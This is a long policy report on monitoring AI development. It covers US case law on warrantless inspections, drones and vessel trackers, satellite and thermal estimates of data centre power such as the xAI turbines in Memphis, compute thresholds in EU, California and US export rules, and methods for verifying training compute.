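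This rule is hard to apply to routine inspections, because an inspector often has no reason to suspect one site more than another. Courts therefore allow "administrative searches" without a warrant if the main purpose is something other than fighting crime. The business must usually have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before the government punishes it for refusing a search.

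A Los Angeles ordinance let police demand a hotel's guest records on the spot and arrest an owner who refused, without first giving the owner a chance to have the demand reviewed. The Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), as Little explains in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*. Brazilian landowners similarly want a hearing before an embargo rather than after it.

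A looser standard applies to "closely regulated" industries, which have such a long history of government oversight that anyone who enters them should expect inspections. The Supreme Court has recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It added junkyards in *New York v. Burger* (1987), which also established the test for these industries. An inspection without a warrant, or any chance to object first, is reasonable if:

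- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry;
- inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work;
- the rules give owners notice and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope, much as a warrant would.

In the *Patel* majority opinion, Justice Sotomayor (2015) rejected Los Angeles's argument that hotels were closely regulated too. She wrote that most of the rules for hotels apply to many other businesses and that running a hotel poses no comparable risk to the public. Lower courts have applied the category more broadly than the Supreme Court, and some have treated commercial trucking and fishing as closely regulated.

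### A chemical plant photographed from the air

In early 1978 the EPA inspected two power plants at Dow Chemical's 2,000-acre complex in Midland, Michigan, with the company's consent. When Dow refused a second visit, the agency hired a commercial photographer instead of asking for a warrant. The photographer flew over the complex at 12,000, 3,000 and 1,200 feet with a standard mapping camera. Dow found out and sued. The company protected the site with a guarded fence, cameras and motion detectors, and said the layout of its outdoor equipment would reveal trade secrets.

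Dow lost in the Supreme Court in 1986. Five of the nine justices held that the photography was not a search, so the EPA needed no warrant. Dow had compared its yards to the ground immediately around a home, which has strong protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger thought the complex was more like an open field, which anyone may look at from the air. He considered it important that the plant was not next to a home and that Dow had done nothing to hide it from aircraft. He also noted that nobody from the EPA had entered the site.

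Dow had conceded that officials could look down from an aircraft with the naked eye, so its case depended heavily on their use of a camera. Burger replied that anyone with an aeroplane and an aerial camera could have taken the same photographs. Power lines half an inch thick were visible in the photographs, but only because they stood out against snow. No recognisable faces or secret documents were visible.

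He added that the government might need a warrant to use "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public", and gave satellites as an example. The government had conceded this point, and the court did not rule on it. The example is also dated, because the Sentinel images used to check European farms are free to anyone. A court that asked what the public can obtain might now treat an ordinary satellite picture much like an aerial photograph. Justice Lewis Powell, who dissented with three colleagues on the search question, predicted this problem, warning that if protection depended on the type of equipment, it would decay as technology advanced.

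Homes have stronger protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had conducted a search when they used a thermal imager from the street to measure the heat coming off a house. The ruling did not settle whether a regulator could do the same to a factory.

Dow also argued that the EPA had no legal power to take the photographs, because the Clean Air Act gave it a right to enter premises but did not mention aircraft. All nine justices rejected this argument. Burger wrote that an agency with power to investigate can use methods of observation open to the public even if Congress has not listed them, just as police can watch traffic from the air.

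### A drone over a family's yard

Todd and Heather Maxon's property in Long Lake Township, Michigan, was much more like a home than Dow's plant was. The township sued Todd Maxon in 2007 for storing salvaged vehicles there, then settled and agreed not to sue again over the same facts. In 2016 neighbours complained that the Maxons were keeping too much junk. The township hired a contractor, who flew a drone over the property three times in 2017 and 2018. The township used the pictures to argue that the amount of junk had grown since the settlement.

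Michigan's Court of Appeals at first ruled that the flights were an unreasonable search. The state's Supreme Court set that decision aside and asked instead whether the township could use the pictures even if it had taken them unlawfully. Under the exclusionary rule, courts refuse to consider evidence that officials obtained through an unconstitutional search. Judges created the rule, which does not appear in the Constitution, to deter police misconduct, and they rarely apply it outside criminal cases.

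In *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, Justice Zahra (2024) wrote for a unanimous court that allowed the township to use the drone photographs as evidence. He weighed the harm of excluding them against the misconduct that exclusion would deter. Trees and buildings hid the yard from the road, so without the drone the township would have struggled to prove its case, and the court would have had to ignore a continuing violation. He cited an earlier US Supreme Court opinion, which gave the example that nobody would stop an agency from ordering repairs at a leaking hazardous waste dump because it had obtained its evidence improperly. He thought exclusion would deter little misconduct, since the case did not involve police looking for a crime.

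It also mattered that the township sought only an injunction, a court order to stop the violation, when it could have sought fines of up to $500 a day. Zahra noted that the answer might be different if a town tried to punish past violations. New York courts have split on that question. One excluded evidence when a village sought penalties for contempt of court, while another allowed it when the fines were only $50. A Michigan regulator with drone footage of doubtful legality therefore has a stronger case for using it when asking a court to stop pollution than when asking it to fine the polluter.

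The Maxons' lawyers objected in the Institute for Justice's *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance* (2024) that the government can now deliberately violate people's rights and still use the evidence in civil court. They have a point, because a town that seeks only injunctions has little reason to stop flying drones. Zahra left open whether evidence could be excluded after more aggressive conduct, but he didn't say what would qualify. The trees hiding the yard also counted against the Maxons because they made the drone pictures harder to replace, which weighed against excluding them, even though hiding a yard would normally strengthen a claim to privacy.

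The court never decided whether the flights were a search. *Long Lake Township v. Maxon*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticises the court for avoiding the question, which leaves other homeowners and drone operators without an answer.

### Trackers on charter boats

Unlike photography, compulsory tracking requires people to carry a device that monitors them, often at their own expense. In 2020 the US fisheries agency issued a rule requiring charter boats with federal permits in the Gulf of Mexico to install a vessel monitoring system (VMS) unit. The unit had to transmit the boat's position at least once an hour, day and night, even on the owner's personal trips. The rule made limited exceptions for boats in port or out of the water.

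Charter boats typically carry six to eight passengers on fishing or sightseeing trips, and their owners earned roughly $26,000 a year after expenses. The tracker cost $3,000, plus $40 to $75 a month, so the first-year cost would be between 13% and 15% of an owner's net income.

A group of captains sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set the rule aside. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Jennifer Elrod (2023) started with the fisheries statute, which lets the agency require equipment that helps enforce the statute, but does not mention tracking. The agency said the trackers would help it check the captains' reports. Elrod replied that the statute calls for data on where and when people fish, what they catch and what gear they use, and that a boat's position reveals none of this. All three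 judges agreed that the equipment provision did not authorise the trackers.

Two of the three judges also held that the costs were out of proportion to the benefits. Captains already had to declare each trip and report their catch, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate trip report. This is the least convincing part of the decision, because an agency that relies on self-reports will often have no way to show that they are false. In Gujarat, only independent rechecks showed how often auditors filed false readings. Elrod accepted that an agency can look for violations without first proving that they occur, but she gave little weight to verification when the record contained no sign of misreporting. The agency might have done better if it had first checked a sample of trips at the dock and published the error rate.

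The agency also mishandled the public consultation. At least three people submitted the same comment saying that detailed tracking would violate their Fourth Amendment right to privacy. The agency took this as a worry about business secrets and promised to keep the data confidential. All three judges held that it had failed to answer the privacy objection, and this failure alone made the rule unlawful.

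Elrod wrote that the trackers very likely violated the Fourth Amendment, but the court did not decide the question. She and one colleague held that charter fishing is not a closely regulated industry. The lower court had considered the fishing industry as a whole, which Elrod thought too broad. Charter boats accounted for about 0.2% of the fishing in the Gulf, and the government had shown no history of searching them without warrants and no danger of overfishing. She rejected the captains' argument that only inherently dangerous industries can count as closely regulated, but treated the threat to the public as one factor among several.

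At the time, courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, another case about fishing boats. Agencies now have a harder time arguing that a statute's general wording lets them require trackers.

### Trackers on lobster boats

In March 2022 a commission of Atlantic states called for trackers on all lobster boats with federal permits. It wanted better data on lobster stocks, stronger enforcement offshore, fewer North Atlantic right whales caught in fishing lines, and information for planning offshore wind and other renewable energy. Federal law requires member states to carry out the commission's plans, and Maine issued its rule in September 2023. The trackers must stay on whenever a boat is in the water, including at the dock and on personal trips.

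Frank Thompson, a Maine lobsterman, lost his challenge in *Thompson v. Wilson* (2025) in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine. Judge O. Rogeriee Thompson wrote the opinion.

| | Gulf charter boats | Maine lobster boats |
|---|---|---|
| Position recorded | At least every hour | Every minute while moving |
| Closely regulated industry? | No, according to two of three judges | Yes, because the lobstermen conceded it |
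| Main ground of decision | The agency's powers and procedure | The Fourth Amendment |
| Result | Court set the rule aside | Court upheld the rule |

The court upheld the more intensive tracking, largely because of concessions by both sides. Maine conceded that tracking was a search, while the lobstermen conceded that their industry was closely regulated and that Maine had a substantial interest in regulating it, which satisfied the first part of the *Burger* test. On appeal, Frank Thompson tried to withdraw the concession about the industry, but the court refused to let him.

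On the second part, he argued that Maine could collect its data less intrusively, such as by recording positions less often or only in federal waters. Judge Thompson replied that these would still be searches without a warrant. The government has to show that it needs to search without one, but it doesn't have to choose the least intrusive method. She added that the data could be skewed if lobstermen had to switch trackers on and off or report their own positions. The Fifth Circuit had found this kind of argument much less persuasive.

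The third part was harder, because a tracker searches continuously while the boat is in the water. Judge Thompson acknowledged that this tested the limits of the doctrine. But lobstermen may haul traps at almost any hour, so a tracker that ran only during office hours would be useless. The device also monitors every boat in the same way, so inspectors cannot use it to single anyone out. It records only time and position, and the rule gives officials no new power to search the boat.

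The ruling left open what officials may do with the data afterwards, because both sides treated the tracker's recording as the search. Courthouse News reports that Sean Donahue, a lawyer for the commission, told the judges that only aggregate data is kept and that law enforcement could not use it to track individual lobstermen. That assurance is hard to reconcile with the plan's stated aim of improving offshore enforcement. A lobsterman fined based on a stored track would have grounds to ask a court to return to the question.

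Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that any agency could use the First Circuit's reasoning to impose continuous GPS tracking on a closely regulated industry. This is a fair reading, since the opinion does little to limit how often a tracker may report. But the opinion's effect is narrower than the warning suggests, because the court never had to decide which industries count as closely regulated.

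Frank Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Thompson Reply* (2026), his lawyers argued that appeals courts disagree about whether *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 ruling on a GPS tracker that police attached to a car, also limits searches by regulators. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026) emphasised that the First Circuit had relied on the parties' concessions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, which doesn't mean that the justices agree with the First Circuit's ruling. The refusal leaves about 1,200 lobstermen subject to tracking, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026).

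Three months earlier, the same court had strengthened protection for location data in criminal investigations. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained records from Google of phones that had been nearby. In *Chatrie v. United States*, the justices held by six votes to three that obtaining the records was a search. An earlier ruling had covered phone records spanning days or months, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the new case concerned only a few hours. Obtaining the records was a search even though a technology company held them, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The justices left it to a lower court to decide whether the search was reasonable. The ruling doesn't undo the Maine decision, because Maine had already conceded that its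 trackers were a search.

### Where AI computing might fit

None of these rulings decides how a court would treat compulsory monitoring of AI computing, and none binds courts outside the United States. Photographs of a data centre's roof and cooling equipment, taken from public airspace, would closely resemble the pictures of Dow's plant. A device that the government required developers to attach to their chips would be closer to a vessel tracker, and its legality would depend on details that the vessel tracker cases have only begun to settle.

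The government would probably struggle to show that AI development is closely regulated. It is not one of the four industries the Supreme Court has recognised as such, and it has no long history of inspections without warrants, although the government could argue that it endangers the public. If AI development is not closely regulated, the government would normally have to give developers a chance to object before punishing them for refusing an inspection. This would hinder inspectors less than it would at sea because a data centre, unlike a vessel, can't leave during the hearing, though its operator could delete records.

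A statute that named the device would avoid the problem that defeated the Gulf rule. A meter that reported only how many operations a chip had performed would also be easier to defend than one that copied a developer's code, just as it helped Maine that its trackers recorded only time and position. In the Dow case, Burger wrote that a device that could hear through walls and record discussions of trade secrets would raise "far more serious questions" than a camera in an aeroplane.

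## What can be seen of AI data centres from outside

Private researchers and campaigners already photograph AI data centres from satellites, aircraft and drones. Their pictures show where a data centre is, how far construction has got and roughly how much power it can use, but not what its chips are doing. In Memphis, Tennessee, thermal pictures showed an AI developer running more than 30 gas turbines, for which it had no air permits. Lawyers and regulators have argued ever since about whether such turbines need permits.

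### Checking announcements against pictures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two very large sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, used ordinary optical images, many of them free. If each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, an analyst can identify most of the equipment around a data centre. The main hall usually has a large, flat, pale roof. Rows of thin boxes beside it are backup generators, units with fans on top are cooling equipment, and a grey lot full of metal frames is a substation, which connects the site to the grid. A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

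In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. A satellite picture from the day before showed freshly disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But a picture from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame did not look nearly complete until August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

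The company had also said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, and anyone following the pictures could have seen that the first date was unrealistic.

The Memphis site is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built to train its chatbot, Grok. A picture of the site shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 megawatts. The third looked about as big as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested that it had the same capacity, and this matches the utility's own figures. This match is weaker evidence than the blind tests of methane satellites, though, because the utility had announced the extra 150 megawatts five months before the picture was taken.

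### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment gives a clue to its power. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses this to estimate the capacity of sites whose owners don't disclose it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers count the cooling units and their fans in satellite pictures, then estimate how much heat each unit can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They calculate the power available for computing like this:

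**Computing power in megawatts = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

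Permits can also help in estimating a data centre's power. Data centres normally need an air permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, although this is less true of the largest sites. Epoch had six estimates of the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

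Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds more uncertainty. Epoch divides the power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the servers and other equipment. The result depends on the type of chip, which Epoch often has to infer from what the company was buying at the time. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for computing and the other equipment adds 74% to the chips' own use, a figure Epoch applies to many servers. The site could run about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each, or 82,000 that draw 700.

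Epoch says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model produced figures between 77% and 118% of other available estimates. However, Epoch had adjusted the model using these same comparisons, so it may be less accurate for new sites. Analysts can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

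In September 2026 Epoch ranked Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre, as the largest it tracked. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in its update of 6 November, moved Colossus 2 to second place. Applying the factor of 1.4 to the top three gives these ranges:

| Data centre | Estimated power for computing | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 740–1,450 MW |
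| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 680–1,320 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 590–1,150 MW |

The ranges overlap so much that the true order could easily be different, but they are narrow enough to show that each site can use electricity on the scale of a city. San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 megawatts on average. The figures are for the power the computers could draw, which may be more than they draw on a given day.

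### The Memphis turbines

xAI opened Colossus in 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines, without first applying for a permit, as Fortune (2025) reported. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Residents noticed the turbines, and in August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers, asked the county health department for the permits. The department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines.

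The Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, gives one side's account of the dispute. On 9 April 2025 the group obtained aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, whom the group describes as speaking for xAI, said only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs couldn't confirm or disprove this, because a turbine can look much the same on or off. So the group arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which showed heat from more than 30 turbines.

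This is good evidence that the mayor was wrong on the day of the flight, but it doesn't show how many hours the turbines ran or how much they emitted. A later study used NASA data to look for the turbines' pollution and found that nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3% after xAI arrived. That evidence is weaker, since traffic, weather and other factories also affect nitrogen dioxide levels.

Officials said an exemption let xAI run the turbines for up to 364 days without a permit. The law centre replied that the exemption did not cover turbines and that more than 364 days had already passed. In June 2025, acting for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, it gave xAI the 60 days' notice that federal law requires before a lawsuit. According to the law centre, xAI then removed all the turbines that had no permit.

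The county approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. According to WREG, a Memphis television station, xAI said its pollution controls would make the plant the lowest-emitting of its kind in the country. The law centre appealed, and xAI answered that it had already decommissioned the temporary turbines and was running only the permitted ones. In December the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to end the appeal, according to the Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper. The law centre says the board considered the case moot, with nothing left to decide.

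A satellite picture from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, which the Federation of American Scientists treats as proof that xAI was complying with its permit. The count is consistent with compliance, but an optical picture can't show whether the pollution controls were working. The Federation also says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which conflicts with the law centre's timeline. The difference matters because 35 turbines would plainly have broken a permit for 15, whereas if xAI had no permit, the dispute was about whether it needed one.

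### A second power plant in Mississippi

xAI powers Colossus 2 from a site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines there would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the EPA stated in a new rule that even portable or temporary turbines do need them.

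Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight, a non-profit newsroom, flew a thermal drone over the site. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 turbines without permits were running. Public records showed that 18 of the 27 turbines on the site had been in use since at least November. The Mississippi regulator did not dispute that turbines were running, but replied that they counted as mobile under state law and that the EPA's rule had not changed this. The EPA declined to discuss the site and referred questions about permits to local authorities.

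In March 2026 the regulator gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines. The NAACP appealed the permit, and in April it sued xAI under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court. The NAACP claims that xAI installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also asked the court to stop the turbines while the case continued. By June there were 57 turbines, up from 18 the previous summer, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

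In June the Justice Department intervened in the case on xAI's behalf, and the Defense Department said that the data centre was critical to national security, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military was using Grok to choose targets in a current conflict.

Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but on 19 October refused to let it end the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit could not go ahead over its objection. On 30 October she rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that lawsuits by private groups under the Clean Air Act are constitutional. She accepted that Mississippi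 had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but said this did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but she has rejected its main reason for not having a permit.

The dispute in Southaven, like the newer objections to Brazil's deforestation alerts, is mainly about the law rather than the pictures. The regulator agreed with the company, so better images would not have led it to act. The pictures could still help the NAACP because the Clean Air Act lets private groups sue. Groups watching for breaches of AI rules could do the same only if those rules also allowed private lawsuits.

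### What the chips are doing

A thermal camera can show that a generator is running, but not what the computers do with the electricity. This is roughly what outsiders can learn about a large data centre:

| Question | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|
| Where is it? | Usually clear once someone knows the approximate location |
| How far has construction got? | Clear from a series of dated pictures |
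| How much power could it use? | A rough estimate from cooling equipment, substations and permits |
| Are its gas turbines running? | Clear from a thermal picture, but only for that moment |
| Which chips does it have? | An inference from the owner's purchases, unless the owner discloses them |
| Who is using them? | Not visible, and contracts are often secret |
| Are they training a model or serving users? | Not visible |
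| Which model are they running? | Not visible |

The owner of a data centre may not be the one using it. Epoch AI lists the original Colossus as belonging to xAI, now part of SpaceX, but gives its user as Anthropic, a rival developer. The building looks the same from above whoever is renting the chips. Several customers can also share a data centre, or one customer can run many jobs there at once.

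An estimate of a site's capacity puts an upper limit on how much computing it can do, but the limit is too high to be much use for enforcing a compute threshold. Epoch estimates that in February 2025 Colossus had the computing power of 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations, which these chips could perform in seven hours at full speed, or in less than a day at a third of that speed. A regulator that knew only the site's capacity couldn't tell a developer that had trained such a model from one that had spent the year answering users' questions. It would need measurements from inside the data centre.

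### Small and disguised sites

Most of this evidence comes from sites that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch usually learns about a data centre from a company announcement, a news report or another database, then looks for it in satellite pictures. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched pictures of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found unfamiliar sites by chance while studying others nearby. Searching a whole country without such clues would be much harder. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centres may look too ordinary for an analyst to find without knowing where to look.

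On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). The figure was about 15% when the database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest ones, so the missing capacity isn't necessarily hidden, just as a fishing boat missing from public tracking data isn't necessarily fishing illegally.

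Sites below about 100 megawatts are easier to miss, but under the same assumptions as before, a 50-megawatt site could still hold nearly 29,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. A company could install them in an existing industrial building and so avoid clearing land and laying foundations, the stage of construction that satellites record best. It could also choose a design with little visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

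A developer that wanted to hide a site would also avoid announcing it or applying for public permits, which would remove two of the sources Epoch relies on most. Software could in principle search satellite pictures for data centres, but it would need many labelled examples and would need to distinguish data centres from a far larger number of warehouses and factories. Even a low false-positive rate could therefore make most of its alerts false.

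Heat may be harder to conceal than fans. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can take thermal images at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests studying whether such images can reveal the heat from data halls and substations. The images might expose a data centre in a converted warehouse if it gives off far more heat than the buildings around it, though an inspector would still have to rule out other hot premises, such as a bakery or a foundry.

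## Measuring compute use and checking training runs

The main AI laws in Europe and California apply to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. Regulators can't determine that number from images of a data centre, so they depend on the developer's figure. Researchers have proposed ways to check this figure from inside the data centre. In one test, software distinguished training from other work about 98% of the time, using only readings such as a chip's temperature and power use. This result holds only if the operator can't forge the readings.

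### Rules that depend on compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU and California use one, and a new American export rule sets a similar threshold for chip capacity.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US chip-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Operations used to train a model | Operations used to train a model | Capacity of the chips that a data centre supplies to certain foreign companies |
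| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 12 million units of "total processing performance" |
| In force since | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model exceeding this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Its technical records, which the Commission can request, must cover the compute and energy used in training.

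The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a short report when releasing it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of these models, normally every three months.

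The law does not require reports to state the amount of compute used. This omission probably matters little for the biggest developers, most of which had published safety frameworks before the law required them. It matters more for a developer near the compute threshold that claims to have stayed below it, because the state would need another way to get the figure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

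New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California may soon go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, among other measures, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The state released its next steps on 18 November.

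### The rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The American rule concerns who uses the chips, regardless of what they train. A Chinese company already needed a US licence to buy advanced AI chips, even for a data centre in another country, but it could rent the same chips there without one. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, had held that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

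The new rule closes much of that gap by controlling the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know the data centre will supply more than the threshold amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chips in linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one system across several buildings. Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

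Total processing performance measures a chip's maximum speed, not how much computation it has done. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so about 750 such chips reach the threshold.

### How big a training run has to be

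Chips rarely work at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful training. The size of a run follows from this formula:

**Chip-days = total operations ÷ (operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)**

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 100,000 chips for 29 days. If each chip and the equipment around it draw 1.4 kilowatts, an assumed figure, the run needs about 140 megawatts. A developer with more time can use fewer chips:

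| Length of the run | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW |
| One year | 7,900 | 11 MW |

The total energy is the same in every row, about 97 gigawatt-hours, but satellite analysts see equipment, not energy. Sites below about 100 megawatts are easier to miss, so a developer could make a run of 10²⁶ FLOP harder to spot by spreading it over three months instead of one. At Europe's threshold, every figure for chips and power is ten times smaller, and a three-month run needs only 4.5 megawatts. However, a rival may release a better model during the longer run.

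The 750 chips that trigger the export rule would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a model that either law would regulate. That makes sense for a rule meant to keep chips from certain companies, but a licence application under it is weak evidence that anyone is training a powerful model.

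### What each check can show

An auditor who wanted to verify a developer's compute figure could combine several checks:

| Check | What it can show | Who must cooperate | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips, and how many | Cloud providers | In use |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Chipmakers and owners | Feasibility studies |
| On-chip counters | Whether a chip is training a model | Whoever runs the machines | Tested on up to eight chips at once |
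| Power meters | Roughly how hard a site is working | The site's owner for meters on site, possibly nobody for measurements of the grid | Simple meters exist, but precise methods are unproven |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | The site's owner | Research stage |
| Re-running part of the training | Whether a declared run produced a given model | The developer | Research stage |

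Customer checks resemble the identity checks that banks make. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new export rule requires data centres and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including on who owns them. An earlier American rule, from January 2026, similarly made some chip exports to China conditional on the buyer screening its own remote users.

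A cloud provider also knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, but this gives only a rough idea of the compute used. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 of the example chips for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well below California's threshold, but at 65% they pass it. The bill is the same in both cases, and would be the same if the customer had used the chips to answer users' questions instead of training a model. Customer checks reveal nothing about a developer that owns its data centres, and when a developer rents from several providers, each may see only part of its compute use.

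Location checks test whether a chip is still in the country where its buyer said it would stay. In one approach, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip can be no more than about 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip look more distant.

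The method fails if someone can copy the key to another device. Some AI chips already have security features that could protect the key, but Baker and colleagues expect the current versions to be hackable. A chip that stops replying is as ambiguous as a fishing vessel that stops broadcasting, since the chip may have broken down, been switched off for repairs or been moved to another country. Even a perfect location check would show only where the chip was, so the auditor would still need to find out what it was doing.

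### Telling training from other work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) provides the strongest published evidence on that question. Nvidia's AI chips have built-in counters that report nine readings, including power use, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip. Some jobs trained AI models, some ran finished models, and others did unrelated work such as scientific simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. They then trained software to recognise AI training from the readings, without access to the developer's code, data or model.

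| Result for 30-second samples | Share |
|---|---|
| All samples classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Training samples recognised as training | 98.9% |
| Other samples wrongly flagged as training | 3.1% |

(The paper describes this test in one place as covering only undisguised work and in another as covering all the work, including training that the researchers had disguised. The second description fits better, because the test used almost all of the jobs.)

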